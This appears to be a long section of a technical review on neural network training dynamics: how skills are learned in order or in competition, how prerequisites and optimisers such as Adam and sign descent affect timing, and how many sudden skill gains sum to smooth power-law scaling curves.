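The timing is also evidence against independent abilities. By around the 20th epoch, the model could draw small blue circles and large blue triangles. If drawing things in blue were a separate ability, small blue triangles should have appeared almost immediately, but they took about another 20 epochs.

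In a follow-up experiment, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024, *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*) looked for the ability inside the network. They trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary labels, some runs succeeded from about step 8,000 and others never did. They then exaggerated the colour label or added a "blue" component to the network's internal signals. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but not before. The change was therefore sudden inside the network as well as in the score.

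This ability seems to have at least two parts: separate control of colour and size, and a connection from the labels to that control. The interventions supplied the connection only at test time, so they do not show whether having it throughout training would have helped the control develop.

*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows how concepts can interact during training in linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. Each group of training examples features one concept, and the test input combines them all. In a one-layer network with small starting weights, the concepts do not affect each other. The learning of each concept follows the curve of a single weight, without a plateau, and is faster if the concept has a stronger signal or more varied examples.

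In a two-layer network with small starting weights, each entry of the matrix that links inputs to outputs first grows at a rate proportional to its size. Some entries mix two concepts, and these can happen to push the output towards the unseen combination. Once the network has nearly learned the stronger concept, the mixing entries shrink back towards zero as a result. The output then gets worse until the network learns the weaker concept.

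Yang and colleagues observed this temporary reversal in a diffusion model that had to combine size and colour. If every component only improved, the error on the combination could never rise, so the abilities were not simply independent in that experiment. The reversal does not show that the abilities speed each other up, because their interaction includes interference.

A more direct test would be to clamp shape and size, supplying both in finished form from the start. If the model cannot learn colour until it has learned shape and size, it should then produce blue triangles before the 40th epoch. If the three attributes multiply only in the score, the colour curve should not shift.

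## Order and waiting among dependent skills

The diffusion model may have learned to draw small blue triangles late because it needed other abilities first. But a skill can also be delayed by one it does not use. *Physics of Skill Learning*, by Ziming Liu and colleagues, describes a *domino effect*, in which one skill starts to improve rapidly just as the network finishes learning another, and traces it to two causes. The later skill may build on the earlier one, its *prerequisite*, or the two may be unrelated but depend on the same weights and so compete for the optimiser's updates.

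### Competition for updates

Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron on two unrelated sparse parities with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. Under gradient flow, learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, so the rarer task should take ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and most of its progress came after the network had learned the common task.

They used Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size. Setting Adam's two averaging constants to zero turns it into *sign descent*, which moves every weight by the same small step η in whichever direction lowers the loss, regardless of its gradient's size.

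Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the strength of the common skill be s₁ = *a* + *b* and that of the rare skill s₂ = *a* − *b*, with both weights starting at zero and the loss

L = 0.9(1 − s₁)² + 0.1(1 − s₂)²

The common skill pushes both weights up with a force of 0.9 (leaving out a shared factor of 2). The rare skill pushes *a* up and *b* down with a force of 0.1. The total is 1.0 on *a* and 0.8 on *b*. Gradient descent moves the weights in these proportions, so s₁ grows by 1.8 for every 0.2 that s₂ grows. This matches the ratio of the skills' frequencies, and neither skill affects the other.

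At first, sign descent raises both weights, *a* and *b*, by η per step, so the common skill s₁ grows by 2η and the rare skill s₂ doesn't grow. The gradient on *b* changes sign only when the common skill's shortfall has dropped to a ninth of the rare skill's. After that, most of the progress is on the rare skill. Since s₁ + s₂ = 2*a*, and *a* rises by η at every step, both skills are complete after 1/η steps. Either skill alone would take half as many steps, and this factor of two doesn't depend on how rare the second skill is.

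Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 weights and two skills in perpendicular directions. The rare skill's learning time grew roughly in proportion to 1/frequency under gradient descent, but levelled off at twice the common skill's time under sign descent. Adam fell in between. None of these losses contains a product of weights or a saddle, so the fact that a skill waits for another and then improves quickly is not enough to show that its components amplify each other.

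### The resource model

To describe many skills at once, Liu and colleagues treat the weights as a limited resource. Let *u*ᵢ be the part of skill *i* that is still missing, which starts at 1, and let *p*ᵢ be the skill's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

The numerator is the size of the skill's gradient, and the fraction is the skill's share of the updates. The constant N₀ stands for updates that help no skill, and η is now an effective learning rate that also depends on the number of weights.

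If N₀ is zero, the shares add up to 1 and the total shortfall drops at the constant rate η. Learning *n* skills then takes a time of *n*/η, regardless of their frequencies. The equations also imply that

u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁)

With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the network has already learned 23% of the rare skill when it has learned 90% of the common one. With 0.99 and 0.01, it has learned only 2%. Skills therefore follow each other like dominoes only if their frequencies are very unequal. In that limit, which Liu and colleagues call the domino model, each skill takes an equal turn, and the *k*-th skill finishes at a time proportional to *k*. (This also changes the predicted scaling exponents.)

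If N₀ is much larger than the sum beside it, the denominator is nearly constant and the model learns each skill independently, as under gradient descent. Liu and colleagues found that N₀ rises with the learning rate and gradient noise, and falls with batch size. They attribute this to finished skills, which keep jittering around their targets and use up updates.

Competition also requires shared weights. Liu and colleagues minimised a sum of four squared terms, each a tenth as important as the one before. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each term had its own weight, but one after another when every weight affected all four. They also trained a small perceptron to square two numbers, one of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost all of 100 runs, learning to square that number took at least twice as long as learning to square the other. When they split the network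 into two separate halves, the two tasks took about equally long in most runs.

This may explain why Muon, which also rescales its updates, can have the opposite effect. Muon makes the independent directions of a weight matrix's update equally large, so skills that lie along different directions resemble terms with their own weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that Muon avoids the saddles at which gradient descent learns one feature at a time. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) found that Muon learns features in parallel with full batches but in sequence with small ones. When gradients are small compared with the noise, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, and the network again lingers near saddles. Noise therefore makes both kinds of rescaled update behave more like gradient descent. Whether the skills are then learned at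 different times depends on whether the loss surface has saddles.

The optimiser matters for language because a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) shows that gradient descent scales poorly with vocabulary size under this distribution, even in a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that when training GPT-2, a small language model, gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. A rule that waiting time is proportional to 1/frequency therefore probably overstates how long real language models take to learn rare skills.

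### Testing for a prerequisite

To separate a prerequisite from competition, Liu and colleagues trained a perceptron on three parities of 32 input bits:

y₁ = x₁x₂,  y₂ = x₃x₄,  y₃ = x₁x₂x₃x₄

The third task, y₃, is the product of the first two, and the network began to learn it just after finishing them. Competition could produce the same order, because a four-bit parity has a weaker initial gradient than a two-bit one. A control experiment replaced y₃ with x₅x₆x₇x₈, which has the same number of bits but shares none with the other tasks. The network learned this replacement much later than it had learned y₃.

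The comparison shows that learning the pairs helped the network learn their product but wasn't necessary, since it could learn a four-bit parity without them, only more slowly. It doesn't show that the network computed y₃ from y₁ and y₂, because learning that bits 1 to 4 matter might have been enough to speed up training.

The resource model represents a prerequisite by multiplying a skill's learning rate by a gate. For y₃ the gate is

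(1 − u₁)^γ (1 − u₂)^γ

which is 0 when either part is entirely missing and 1 when both are complete. Liu and colleagues report that the model matches the experiment with γ = 0.01, but this value would open the gate almost at once. With each part only 1% learned, the gate would already stand at 0.91. A larger exponent would produce the wait. With γ = 10, the gate is about one millionth when both parts are half learned and 0.12 when both are 90% learned.

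The resource model also leaves out the feedback that accelerates parity learning. To fit the unrelated four-bit task, Liu and colleagues had to raise the task's frequency setting from 0.0045 to 0.08 after 2,000 steps, although its real frequency never changed. They explain that parity gradients are small at first and grow as the network approaches a solution. The model can calculate the order in which skills are learned from known dependencies, but it doesn't explain the shape of each skill's learning curve.

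*On the creation of narrow AI* reports a much stronger dependence. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on four 4-bit parities among 64 task bits and on the 16-bit parity of all the relevant bits. Of 40 networks, 27 learned the 16-bit task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the 16-bit task learned it within two billion examples, though they saw five times as many examples of that task. The multilinear model would predict no such difference.

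The number of possible subsets makes this difference plausible. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already has the four parities only needs to combine four values. Consistent with this, networks with a second hidden layer, which could combine the parities, learned much faster than those with one. But the simpler tasks helped even the networks with one hidden layer, so combining earlier features in a later layer can't be the whole explanation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call the task fairly contrived and leave open how often real skills depend on each other this strongly.

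### Demand and conditional complexity

Minniti and colleagues, who estimate learning time as conditional complexity (difficulty given what the network can already do) divided by frequency, turn this into a rule for what the network learns next:

priority = demand / conditional complexity

*Demand* is the share of examples that require a computation, even if only as an intermediate step. The network should next learn the accessible computation with the highest priority.

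The rule comes from one small step of gradient descent. Suppose a missing computation lies a distance *d* away in weight space, and each example that needs it contributes an average push of *s* towards it. If a share *p* of the examples need it and the others contribute nothing on average, a step of size η covers a distance of η*ps*. The learning time is therefore *d*/(η*ps*), and the conditional complexity is *d*/*s*. Learning another computation can lower the conditional complexity by reducing *d* or increasing *s*.

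Researchers can rarely measure conditional complexity in advance, which makes the rule hard to test. If they infer it from the learning times, the rule can fit any order. A better test keeps the functions the same and varies only how often each is needed.

For this purpose, Minniti and colleagues built *hierarchical sparse parity*. The tasks form trees, and each node has its own parity over a few input bits. A root's answer is its own parity. Every other node's answer is the NAND of its own parity and its parent's answer, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives the bits, a label for the node and the correct answer, but no information about the tree. If the nodes combined their values by parity instead, each chain would reduce to one larger parity, and the order of the steps would not matter.

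A network can also reduce its loss on NAND by learning to use one input before the other. Suppose the two inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that uses neither input can do no better than predict 1 with probability three-quarters, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits. If it uses one input, its loss is zero when that input is 0, because the answer must be 1, and 1 bit when that input is 1, because the answer then depends entirely on the other input. The average loss is therefore half a bit, and it drops to zero when the network uses both inputs. With parity, using only one input would leave the loss at a full bit. A NAND target therefore has easier terms that a network can learn first, like a staircase target.

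In one experiment, 32 tasks each combined a single private bit with a three-bit parity that eight tasks shared. On the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight, the network learned the private bit by about step 750 and the shared parity by about step 12,550. The loss stayed near half a bit in between. The network learned the parity later even though eight tasks depended on it, so the parity's greater difficulty must have outweighed the advantage of being shared. This is a single run, and Minniti and colleagues note that the plateau doesn't prove that the network computes the answer from these two parts.

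### When a child comes before its parent

Minniti and colleagues then trained networks on 48 functions in two levels and varied how often the training data asked for a child's answer compared with its parent's. Over three random starts, there were 96 pairs of parent and child to compare:

| Child questions per parent question | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the network learned the child first | 0 | 7 | 73 |

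The functions were the same in all three conditions, so being a composite doesn't fix a skill's place in the order. A child's answer depends on its parent's parity, so a network that answers the child's question correctly must take that parity into account. It may still fail when asked for the parity itself, because information a network uses for one question isn't automatically available for another.

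Minniti and colleagues also reconstructed the loss curves in two ways, first treating every task as a separate unit and then assuming that a child always builds on its parent. At a ratio of 5, the median error was 0.070 bits with separate units and 0.136 bits with children built on parents, which suggests that the networks mostly learned the children directly. At a ratio of 1.1, the two reconstructions were identical, so the parent-first order there doesn't prove that the networks reused the parents' computations.

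Depth had little effect on learning time in a larger hierarchy of 60 nodes. Learning time was almost inversely proportional to how often questions about a node appeared in the data, and each extra level multiplied learning time by only about 1.14. A node four levels below a root would take about 1.7 times as long to learn as an equally frequent root.

### The order of skills in language models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Emmy Liu and colleagues tested for a similar order in real pretraining. Under their *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, skills emerge in a stable order, with composite skills appearing after their parts, even though nobody arranges the training text from easy to hard. They tested models from four public families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), using about 20 saved copies of each from the first trillion tokens of training.

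The 53 simple tasks included copying, forming plurals, translating words and naming capital cities. The 38 composite tasks chained such operations. For example, the model had to turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing the word's form and converting it to uppercase. A task counted as learned once accuracy passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19, it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. All tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. But when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5. A weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task.

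The three strongest exceptions all involved finding a first letter. One likely reason is that a model can sometimes do the composite task without translating. For example, "hello" and its Spanish translation start with the same letter. The tests may also differ in more than composition, since the simple version uses a whole sentence and the translation tasks use single words.

A model usually passes the threshold on a composite skill later than on its parts, but this order does not show that the parts help it learn the composite. Scoring the composite as the product of the scores on its parts would, by itself, also produce this order.

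### One fact that unlocks many inferences

A composite can also wait because the training data do not yet determine its answer. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this in a model that gives every entity a position **x** and every relation a displacement **r**. The fact that *a* stands in relation *r* to *b* becomes the equation

**x**ₐ + **r** − **x**_b = 0

and training reduces the squared error of each equation. Suppose that taking an *x* step and then a *y* step always leads to the same place as one *z* step. The model has to discover that **r**_z = **r**ₓ + **r**_y, since nothing builds this law in.

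Because the facts are linear equations, one can calculate whether they determine the law. If they don't, the model can fit every fact and still get the composition wrong, and more training on the same facts won't correct it. Even when the facts do determine the law, learning it takes time. With a single table of positions and displacements, the law's error is a sum of terms that shrink as e^(−λt/τ), where τ sets the time scale and each λ measures how strongly the facts constrain one combination of positions and displacements. The λs form the spectrum in the theory's name.

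In one experiment, the model learned two grids of entities that used the same relations. A few fixed reference points determined the first grid's location. The facts about the second grid determined its shape but not its location, because shifting the whole grid leaves every equation satisfied. A single fact connecting the grids determines the second grid's location, and therefore every comparison between the two grids at once.

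Rydel tested 80 such comparisons in 200 artificial worlds. The model's table was either a single matrix or a product of two or three matrices:

| Matrices | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the linking fact | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correct 30,000 epochs later, with the link | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| Correct 30,000 epochs later, without it | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Median epochs until 72 were correct | 24,082 | 3,771 | 2,250 |

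The inferences became possible immediately, but learning them took thousands of epochs. The matrix products learned faster here, but even the single matrix learned nearly all the comparisons, so this kind of unlocking doesn't depend on multiplied weights.

The link also disrupted earlier knowledge. In 468 of the 600 linked runs, the model lost at least one of 24 facts it had learned before, and it later recovered them in all but one of those runs. With a single matrix, this can happen because the new fact directly moves only its own two entities and the relation between them, and the rest of the grid adjusts afterward. The theory predicted the learning times closely, but Rydel tested it only on linear networks and additive relations, so it may not apply to language models.

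### Does composition always delay learning?

Training on a composite skill's parts can help a network learn it sooner, but the network doesn't always learn the parts first. The network learned the four-bit product only after its two pairs, but much sooner than an unrelated four-bit parity. With frequent enough questions, networks learned most NAND composites before their parents.

Even when one skill depends on another, a model can learn them in the reverse of the order a person would expect. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the units, because each column's carry affects the next. The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer backwards.

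The reason is that some correlations are visible before others. A large hundreds digit in any of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely. The units digit of one number doesn't correlate with the units digit of the sum, because adding the other three makes every result equally likely. A correlation appears once the network has information about the carry. If four digits produced no carry, their sum is at most 9, so the digit in the answer can't be smaller than any of the four. Learning about the higher digits can provide this information about carries.

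To test the dependence, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The transformers then failed to learn any of the lower digits. Random answers add noise to the gradients, so the researchers ran another version in which the answers were correct but the thousands digit did not count towards the loss. Error rates on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Learning the thousands digit was thus a prerequisite for learning the units digit, even though the units digit can be calculated without it.

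Other tasks showed no single order. When multiplying a long number by one digit, the transformers learned the answer's digits from both ends inwards. When comparing two four-digit numbers, they learned several parts of the rule in parallel, and these interfered with each other. The model first learned to compare thousands digits. At around step 200, it began to answer "equal" when the other digits matched, and temporarily got worse at pairs such as 5241 and 3241. In sorting, it learned the lengths of the numbers early and then the four digit positions together. It sometimes mistakenly joined the first digits of one number to the last digits of another.

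## How many sudden gains add up to a smooth power law

How often each skill is needed affects both the order in which a network learns its skills and the shape of its total loss curve. If a few skills are very common and many are rare, a long series of separate drops in loss can add up to a power law like the ones Kaplan and colleagues measured in language models.

### The loss from skills not yet learned

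Let the skills have the same kind of frequencies as in multitask sparse parity, but with no end to the list. The *k*-th most common skill then has the frequency

pₖ = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all *k*. Suppose that each example needs exactly one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its examples by the same amount Δ for every skill. A network that has learned the *K* most common skills still has the extra loss Δ on every example that needs a rarer one. Its remaining loss, meaning the part that further learning could remove, is

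Δ(p_{K+1} + p_{K+2} + …) ≈ Δ K^(−α) / (αζ(1+α))

The approximation replaces the sum with the integral of k^(−(1+α)) from *K* to infinity, which is K^(−α)/α. Michaud and colleagues derived the power law this way in their quantization model. When they let Δ vary with the skill's rank in several ways, they again found exact power laws or power laws with a small logarithmic correction.

When α = 0.5, the most common skill accounts for 38% of the examples. Once the network has learned 10 skills, 24% of the original loss remains, and after 100, 7.6% remains. Each further tenfold increase in *K* divides the remaining loss by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

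### From skills to parameters, data, time and compute

A developer can't directly set the number of learned skills *K*, so the next step is to work out how it depends on each resource.

If every skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count *N*, so the remaining loss is proportional to N^(−α).

For data scaling, suppose a network needs the same number of examples, τ, to learn each skill. A dataset of *D* examples contains about *D*pₖ examples of skill *k*, so the rarest skill the network can learn, skill *K*, satisfies *D*p_K = τ. This makes *K* proportional to *D*^(1/(1+α)) and the remaining loss proportional to *D*^(−α/(1+α)).

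The exponent for training time *T* is also α/(1+α) if a skill's takeoff time is proportional to 1/pₖ, as in the multilinear model. In a run that uses each example only once, time and data grow together, and the two limits have the same exponent.

The exponent for compute depends on how a developer divides it between model size *N* and the number of training steps *T*, where compute is *C* = *NT*. If the network is too large, training ends before it has learned all the skills it has room for, but if it is too small, it fills up early and learns nothing from the remaining steps. With the best split, training lasts just long enough to learn the last skill that fits, which requires *T* to grow as N^(1+α). Compute then grows as N^(2+α), and the remaining loss is proportional to C^(−α/(α+2)).

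To see the difference in practice, suppose α = 0.5, each skill needs 4 hidden units and 800 examples (the numbers that Nam and colleagues fitted for parities), and the most common skill takes 1,000 steps:

| Skills learned | Loss remaining | Hidden units | Examples | Steps | Units × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 4 | 2,090 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 24% | 40 | 66,100 | 31,600 | 1.3 million |
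| 100 | 7.6% | 400 | 2.1 million | 1 million | 400 million |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 4,000 | 66 million | 31.6 million | 126 billion |

Halving the remaining loss takes 4 times as many units, 8 times as many examples or steps, and 32 times as much compute.

The result for data is older than the quantization model. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that simply memorises. It stores each item it sees with its label, answers correctly if the item comes up again, and otherwise makes an error. After *n* examples, the probability of an error on the next one is

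Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

since an error requires that item *k* comes up now and has never come up before. Items much more common than 1/*n* have almost certainly appeared already, and items much rarer than 1/*n* almost certainly haven't. The sum therefore behaves like the tail beyond pₖ = 1/*n*, and it falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

Hutter wanted to explain why the error of large networks falls with an exponent below one half, when in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters it usually falls as 1/*n* or 1/√*n*. Hutter conjectured that any explanation needs data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn. In this model, the small exponents come from item frequencies that fall as a power law with rank. If the frequencies fall exponentially instead, the error falls as 1/*n*, even though the list of items is endless.

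Minniti and colleagues drop the convenient assumption that every skill needs the same number of parameters and examples. If the parameters needed for skill *k* grow as k^δ, the exponent for model size drops from α to α/(1+δ). If the number of examples needed grows as k^δ, the exponent for data drops from α/(1+α) to α/(1+α+δ). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the exponent is 0.33 instead of 0.5 for model size, and 0.25 instead of 0.33 for data. One therefore can't infer the frequency distribution from a measured exponent without also knowing how the parameters or examples a skill needs depend on its rarity.

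### Why the total is smooth

The network may learn each skill suddenly, but each successive skill accounts for a smaller share of the remaining loss. Learning the *k*-th skill removes about α/*k* of the loss left at that point. For α = 0.5, the first skill removes 38%, the tenth 5% and the hundredth 0.5%. A 0.5% drop is hard to see on a loss curve even if it happens in a single step.

The drops also come closer together on a logarithmic time axis. Takeoff times are proportional to k^(1+α), so with natural logarithms the distance between takeoffs *k* and *k* + 1 is

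(1 + α) ln(1 + 1/k) ≈ (1 + α)/k

Nam and colleagues derived the exponent from these two approximations. Learning one more skill lowers the loss by the fraction α/*k* and takes a fraction (1 + α)/*k* more time. Their ratio, α/(1+α), is the slope of the loss curve on log-log axes.

Each takeoff has the same width on the logarithmic axis, because a rarer skill follows the same logistic curve stretched in time. If every skill starts at one millionth of its final strength, it rises from 10% to 90% of that strength while the elapsed training time grows by a factor of 1.38. For α = 0.5, the second skill takes off 2.8 times as late as the first, the third 1.8 times as late as the second, and the sixth only 1.3 times as late as the fifth. The sixth skill therefore passes 10% before the fifth reaches 90%, and all later neighbouring takeoffs overlap too. By the time 100 skills have passed 90%, about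 24 others are between 10% and 90%.

The overlap helps to blur the steps, but the exponent doesn't depend on it, or on the shape of the individual curves. Let F(pₖT) be the fraction of skill *k*'s loss that remains at time *T*, where *F* is any curve that falls quickly enough from 1 to 0. The total is

L(T) = Δ Σ pₖF(pₖT)

If we approximate the sum by an integral and measure rank in units of T^(1/(1+α)), the time T appears only in a factor of T^(−α/(1+α)) in front of the integral. The power law is therefore the same whether *F* is a vertical step, a logistic curve or the exponential curve of a single weight. So a power law in the total loss is not evidence that the components of a skill amplify each other.

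Experiments on multitask sparse parity can measure both the total loss and the loss on each task. Michaud and colleagues saw abrupt drops on their 500 tasks, which added up to a mean loss that fell roughly as a power law in time, data and model size. They used α = 0.4, networks with 10 to 500 hidden units, and datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The results for model size were noisier than those for data, perhaps because the starting weights influence which tasks a small network learns. When Minniti and colleagues used 64 unrelated parities, the fall in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in the median task's loss.

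Minniti and colleagues also compared fitted exponents with predicted ones for three frequency distributions. The two differed by 1.4% to 5.7% for model size and by 10% to 27% for data. The data fits covered only the middle of each run, between an early and a late plateau, and depended on the choice of endpoints. Both experiments use data that the researchers built to satisfy the theory's assumption about frequencies, so they show that the mechanism can work in a trained network, but not whether it operates in natural data.

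### When the steps stay visible

The sudden gains blur into a smooth curve only when there are many skills and none dominates the remaining loss. With just five skills, the curve ends before the gains merge.

A steeper frequency distribution keeps more takeoffs separate. With the same starting strengths, the first twelve takeoffs are separate at α = 3, compared with the first five at α = 0.5. Smaller starting weights have a weaker effect. At α = 0.5, lowering the starting strength from one millionth to one trillionth raises the number of separate takeoffs only from five to nine, because the width of a takeoff on the logarithmic axis shrinks only in proportion to the logarithm of the starting strength.

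If skill frequencies fall exponentially, the steps never merge. Suppose each skill is one-tenth as frequent as the one before. Each takeoff then takes ten times as long to arrive as the one before, and removes 90% of the remaining loss. On logarithmic axes, the loss is a regular staircase with an average slope of −1, as in Hutter's 1/*n* law. Hutter notes more generally that if frequencies differ widely, the error curve goes through phases, each dominated by a different group of items.

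A single skill can also stand out from an otherwise smooth curve if it accounts for an unusually large share of the remaining loss. Induction heads are a likely example, since they appeared at the same time as a visible bump in the total loss of the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied.

Finally, a network may learn many pieces at nearly the same time. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with an artificial grammar, in which a class label expands into strings of symbols through several levels of rules. A network can learn the lowest-level rules only once it has enough data to tell real correlations from sampling noise. For classification, this takes about vm^L examples, where *v* is the number of symbols, *m* the number of rules per symbol and *L* the number of levels, and the learning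 curve is one large S-shape centred on that number. A smooth power law needs many pieces whose thresholds are spread over a wide range.

### Exact constants and conditions

The exponents above assume that only one resource is scarce. Nam and colleagues proved for the multilinear model how plentiful the others have to be. In the table, *N* is the number of skills that the model contains, and *T* is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate and the target size:

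| Scarce resource | Remaining loss | Sufficient conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | N^(−α) | T much larger than N^(1+α), D much larger than T³ |
| Time | T^(−α/(1+α)) | N^(1+α) much larger than T, D much larger than T³ and NT² |
| Data | D^(−α/(1+α)) | N^(1+α) much larger than D, T somewhat larger than D log D |
| Compute | C^(−α/(α+2)) | T in proportion to N^(1+α), D much larger than T³ |

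The conditions that compare *N* with *T* or *D* follow from which limit the network reaches first. The requirement that *D* exceed T³ is much stronger than the simple argument suggests. It makes the sampling errors in the proof negligible, but the proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

Nam and colleagues also calculated the constants in front of the power laws, which show how accurate the simple argument is. The constant for model size matches the tail sum exactly. For data, the model with built-in skills needs only one example of each skill, but chance determines which skills a dataset contains. With α = 0.5 and a million examples, the exact constant gives a remaining loss of 0.94% of the original. The simple argument, which assumes that the network learns only the skills whose expected count is at least one, gives 1.05%.

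The constant for time depends on the starting weights. When they are small, it is proportional to

(ln(S/R₀))^(α/(1+α))

where R₀/S is the starting strength as a share of the final strength. This is the constant one would get by treating each takeoff as an instant jump at the moment the skill reaches half strength. Going from a starting strength of one millionth to one trillionth, with α = 0.5, raises the loss at any given late time by 26% and leaves the slope unchanged. The initialization scale therefore shifts the total curve, even though it can decide whether the first few steps are visible.

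These results also assume that the list of skills is practically endless, which is a demanding requirement when α is small. If there are only N skills, the remaining loss is proportional to K^(−α) − N^(−α) and falls faster than a power law. Nam and colleagues ran the multilinear model with 50,000 skills and α = 0.1, and the loss clearly departed from the predicted line. By the formula, the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes has already doubled when the model has learned just 49 skills. Fitting a power law plus a constant could hide this departure, because the constant would absorb the N^(−α) term. The fit would then understate the loss that remains when every skill is complete.

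### Features that the network has to find

Ren and colleagues also derived scaling laws for their network, which has to find its features instead of merely scaling them up. In symbols, its target is a sum over hidden directions vₖ with coefficients aₖ:

y = Σ aₖσ(vₖ·x)

The takeoff time of direction vₖ is roughly inversely proportional to aₖ, and learning it removes an amount of squared error proportional to aₖ². For this amount to fall as k^(−(1+α)), as in the earlier sections of the argument, the coefficients have to fall as k^(−(1+α)/2). (Ren and colleagues call this exponent β, so 2β = 1 + α.)

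Each takeoff is even sharper than a logistic curve. When σ is the fourth Hermite polynomial, the squared overlap *u* between a unit and its hidden direction initially obeys du/dt = 8aₖu², so

u(t) = 1 / (1/u₀ − 8aₖt)

Halfway through the wait, *u* has only doubled from its starting value u₀, which is roughly one divided by the number of inputs. After 99% of the wait, *u* is 100 times u₀, which is still small in a network with many thousands of inputs. As the number of inputs grows, the takeoff's share of the wait shrinks toward zero, and on a logarithmic time axis the takeoff approaches a vertical step.

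The total is a power law nonetheless, but its exponent depends on what one holds fixed. If takeoff times are proportional to k^b, the number of skills learned by time *T* grows as T^(1/b), and the remaining loss is proportional to

T^(−α/b)

The exponent that Ziyin and colleagues obtained from quadratic forms has the same structure. For skills that differ in frequency, *b* is 1 + α. In Ren and colleagues' setting, *b* is half as large, because the speed of learning is proportional to the coefficient and the loss is proportional to its square. With a fixed learning rate, the loss then falls as T^(−2α/(1+α)), which is twice the usual exponent.

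The advantage disappears when one counts examples and chooses the best learning rate for each budget. Noise from individual examples can hide the signal of a weak direction, so the proof requires a learning rate proportional to the smallest coefficient that training should reach. Lowering the learning rate makes training proportionally longer. The number of examples needed for direction *k* then grows as k^(1+α), and the exponent is again α/(1+α). This law applies across separate runs, each planned for its own length, so it doesn't describe the loss curve within a single run.

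The exponent for the number of hidden units is again α, because a network with *m* units can learn about *m* directions, up to logarithmic factors. That is more than one might expect when the units start in random directions, and earlier work on similar targets needed far wider networks.

Besides the conditions on the target described in the section on the multilinear model, the theorem requires a fresh Gaussian input at every step, extremely small starting weights and a very small learning rate. It also ties each unit's output weight to the length of its input weights, so that both layers grow together. As a check, Ren and colleagues trained networks of different widths, using exact gradients and α = 0.6, on a target with 1,024 directions in 2,048 dimensions, many more directions than the theorem allows for that number of inputs. With a fixed learning rate, the predicted exponent for optimally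 divided compute is 2α/(3+α), or one third. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which they attribute to the finite number of directions.

### Parallel and sequential learning

So far, each skill has learned independently of the others. In the domino model, skills take equal turns, so *b* is 1 and the remaining loss falls as T^(−α). *Physics of Skill Learning* compares this prediction with that of the quantization model. It uses k^(−α) for skill frequencies, so its α equals 1 + α here. Its time exponents, (α − 1)/α for the quantization model and α − 1 for the domino model, therefore become α/(1+α) and α.

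| | Takeoff time of skill k | Exponent for time | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel learning, speed proportional to frequency | k^(1+α) | α/(1+α) | 0.33 |
| Sequential learning, equal turns | k | α | 0.50 |
| Ren and colleagues, fixed learning rate | k^((1+α)/2) | 2α/(1+α) | 0.67 |

Both accounts in *Physics of Skill Learning* predict an exponent of α for model size. With sequential learning, time has the same exponent, so compute is best used by increasing size and time in equal proportion, which gives C^(−α/2). For α = 0.5, halving the remaining loss then takes 4 times as many steps and 16 times as much compute, compared with 8 and 32 times under the other account. Sequential learning also shows that the total loss can look smooth without any two skills improving at the same time, because the individual drops become too small to see.

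Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which each skill is a direction in weight space. Sign descent gave time exponents close to the sequential prediction, especially for steep frequency distributions, while Adam gave smaller exponents. These simulations had 1,000 skills and far fewer weights, so the skills had to share directions, and the exponent for model size was larger than α. At α = 0, where the tail-sum formula predicts no improvement, the model-size exponent was about 0.34.

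They then trained real networks on multitask sparse parity, again with 500 tasks, using four settings of Adam's averaging constants. They measured the exponent for time from the slope of the loss between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in a network with 300 hidden units, and the exponent for model size by comparing networks of different widths after 100,000 steps. Neither prediction held exactly. With the best-performing settings, both exponents tended to lie between α/(1+α) and α. The exponent for model size also changed with the optimiser, and was consistently lower with both constants at 0.9 than with the default settings. Neither account predicts this change, but both assume unlimited training, and narrow networks may not have finished learning after 100,000 steps.

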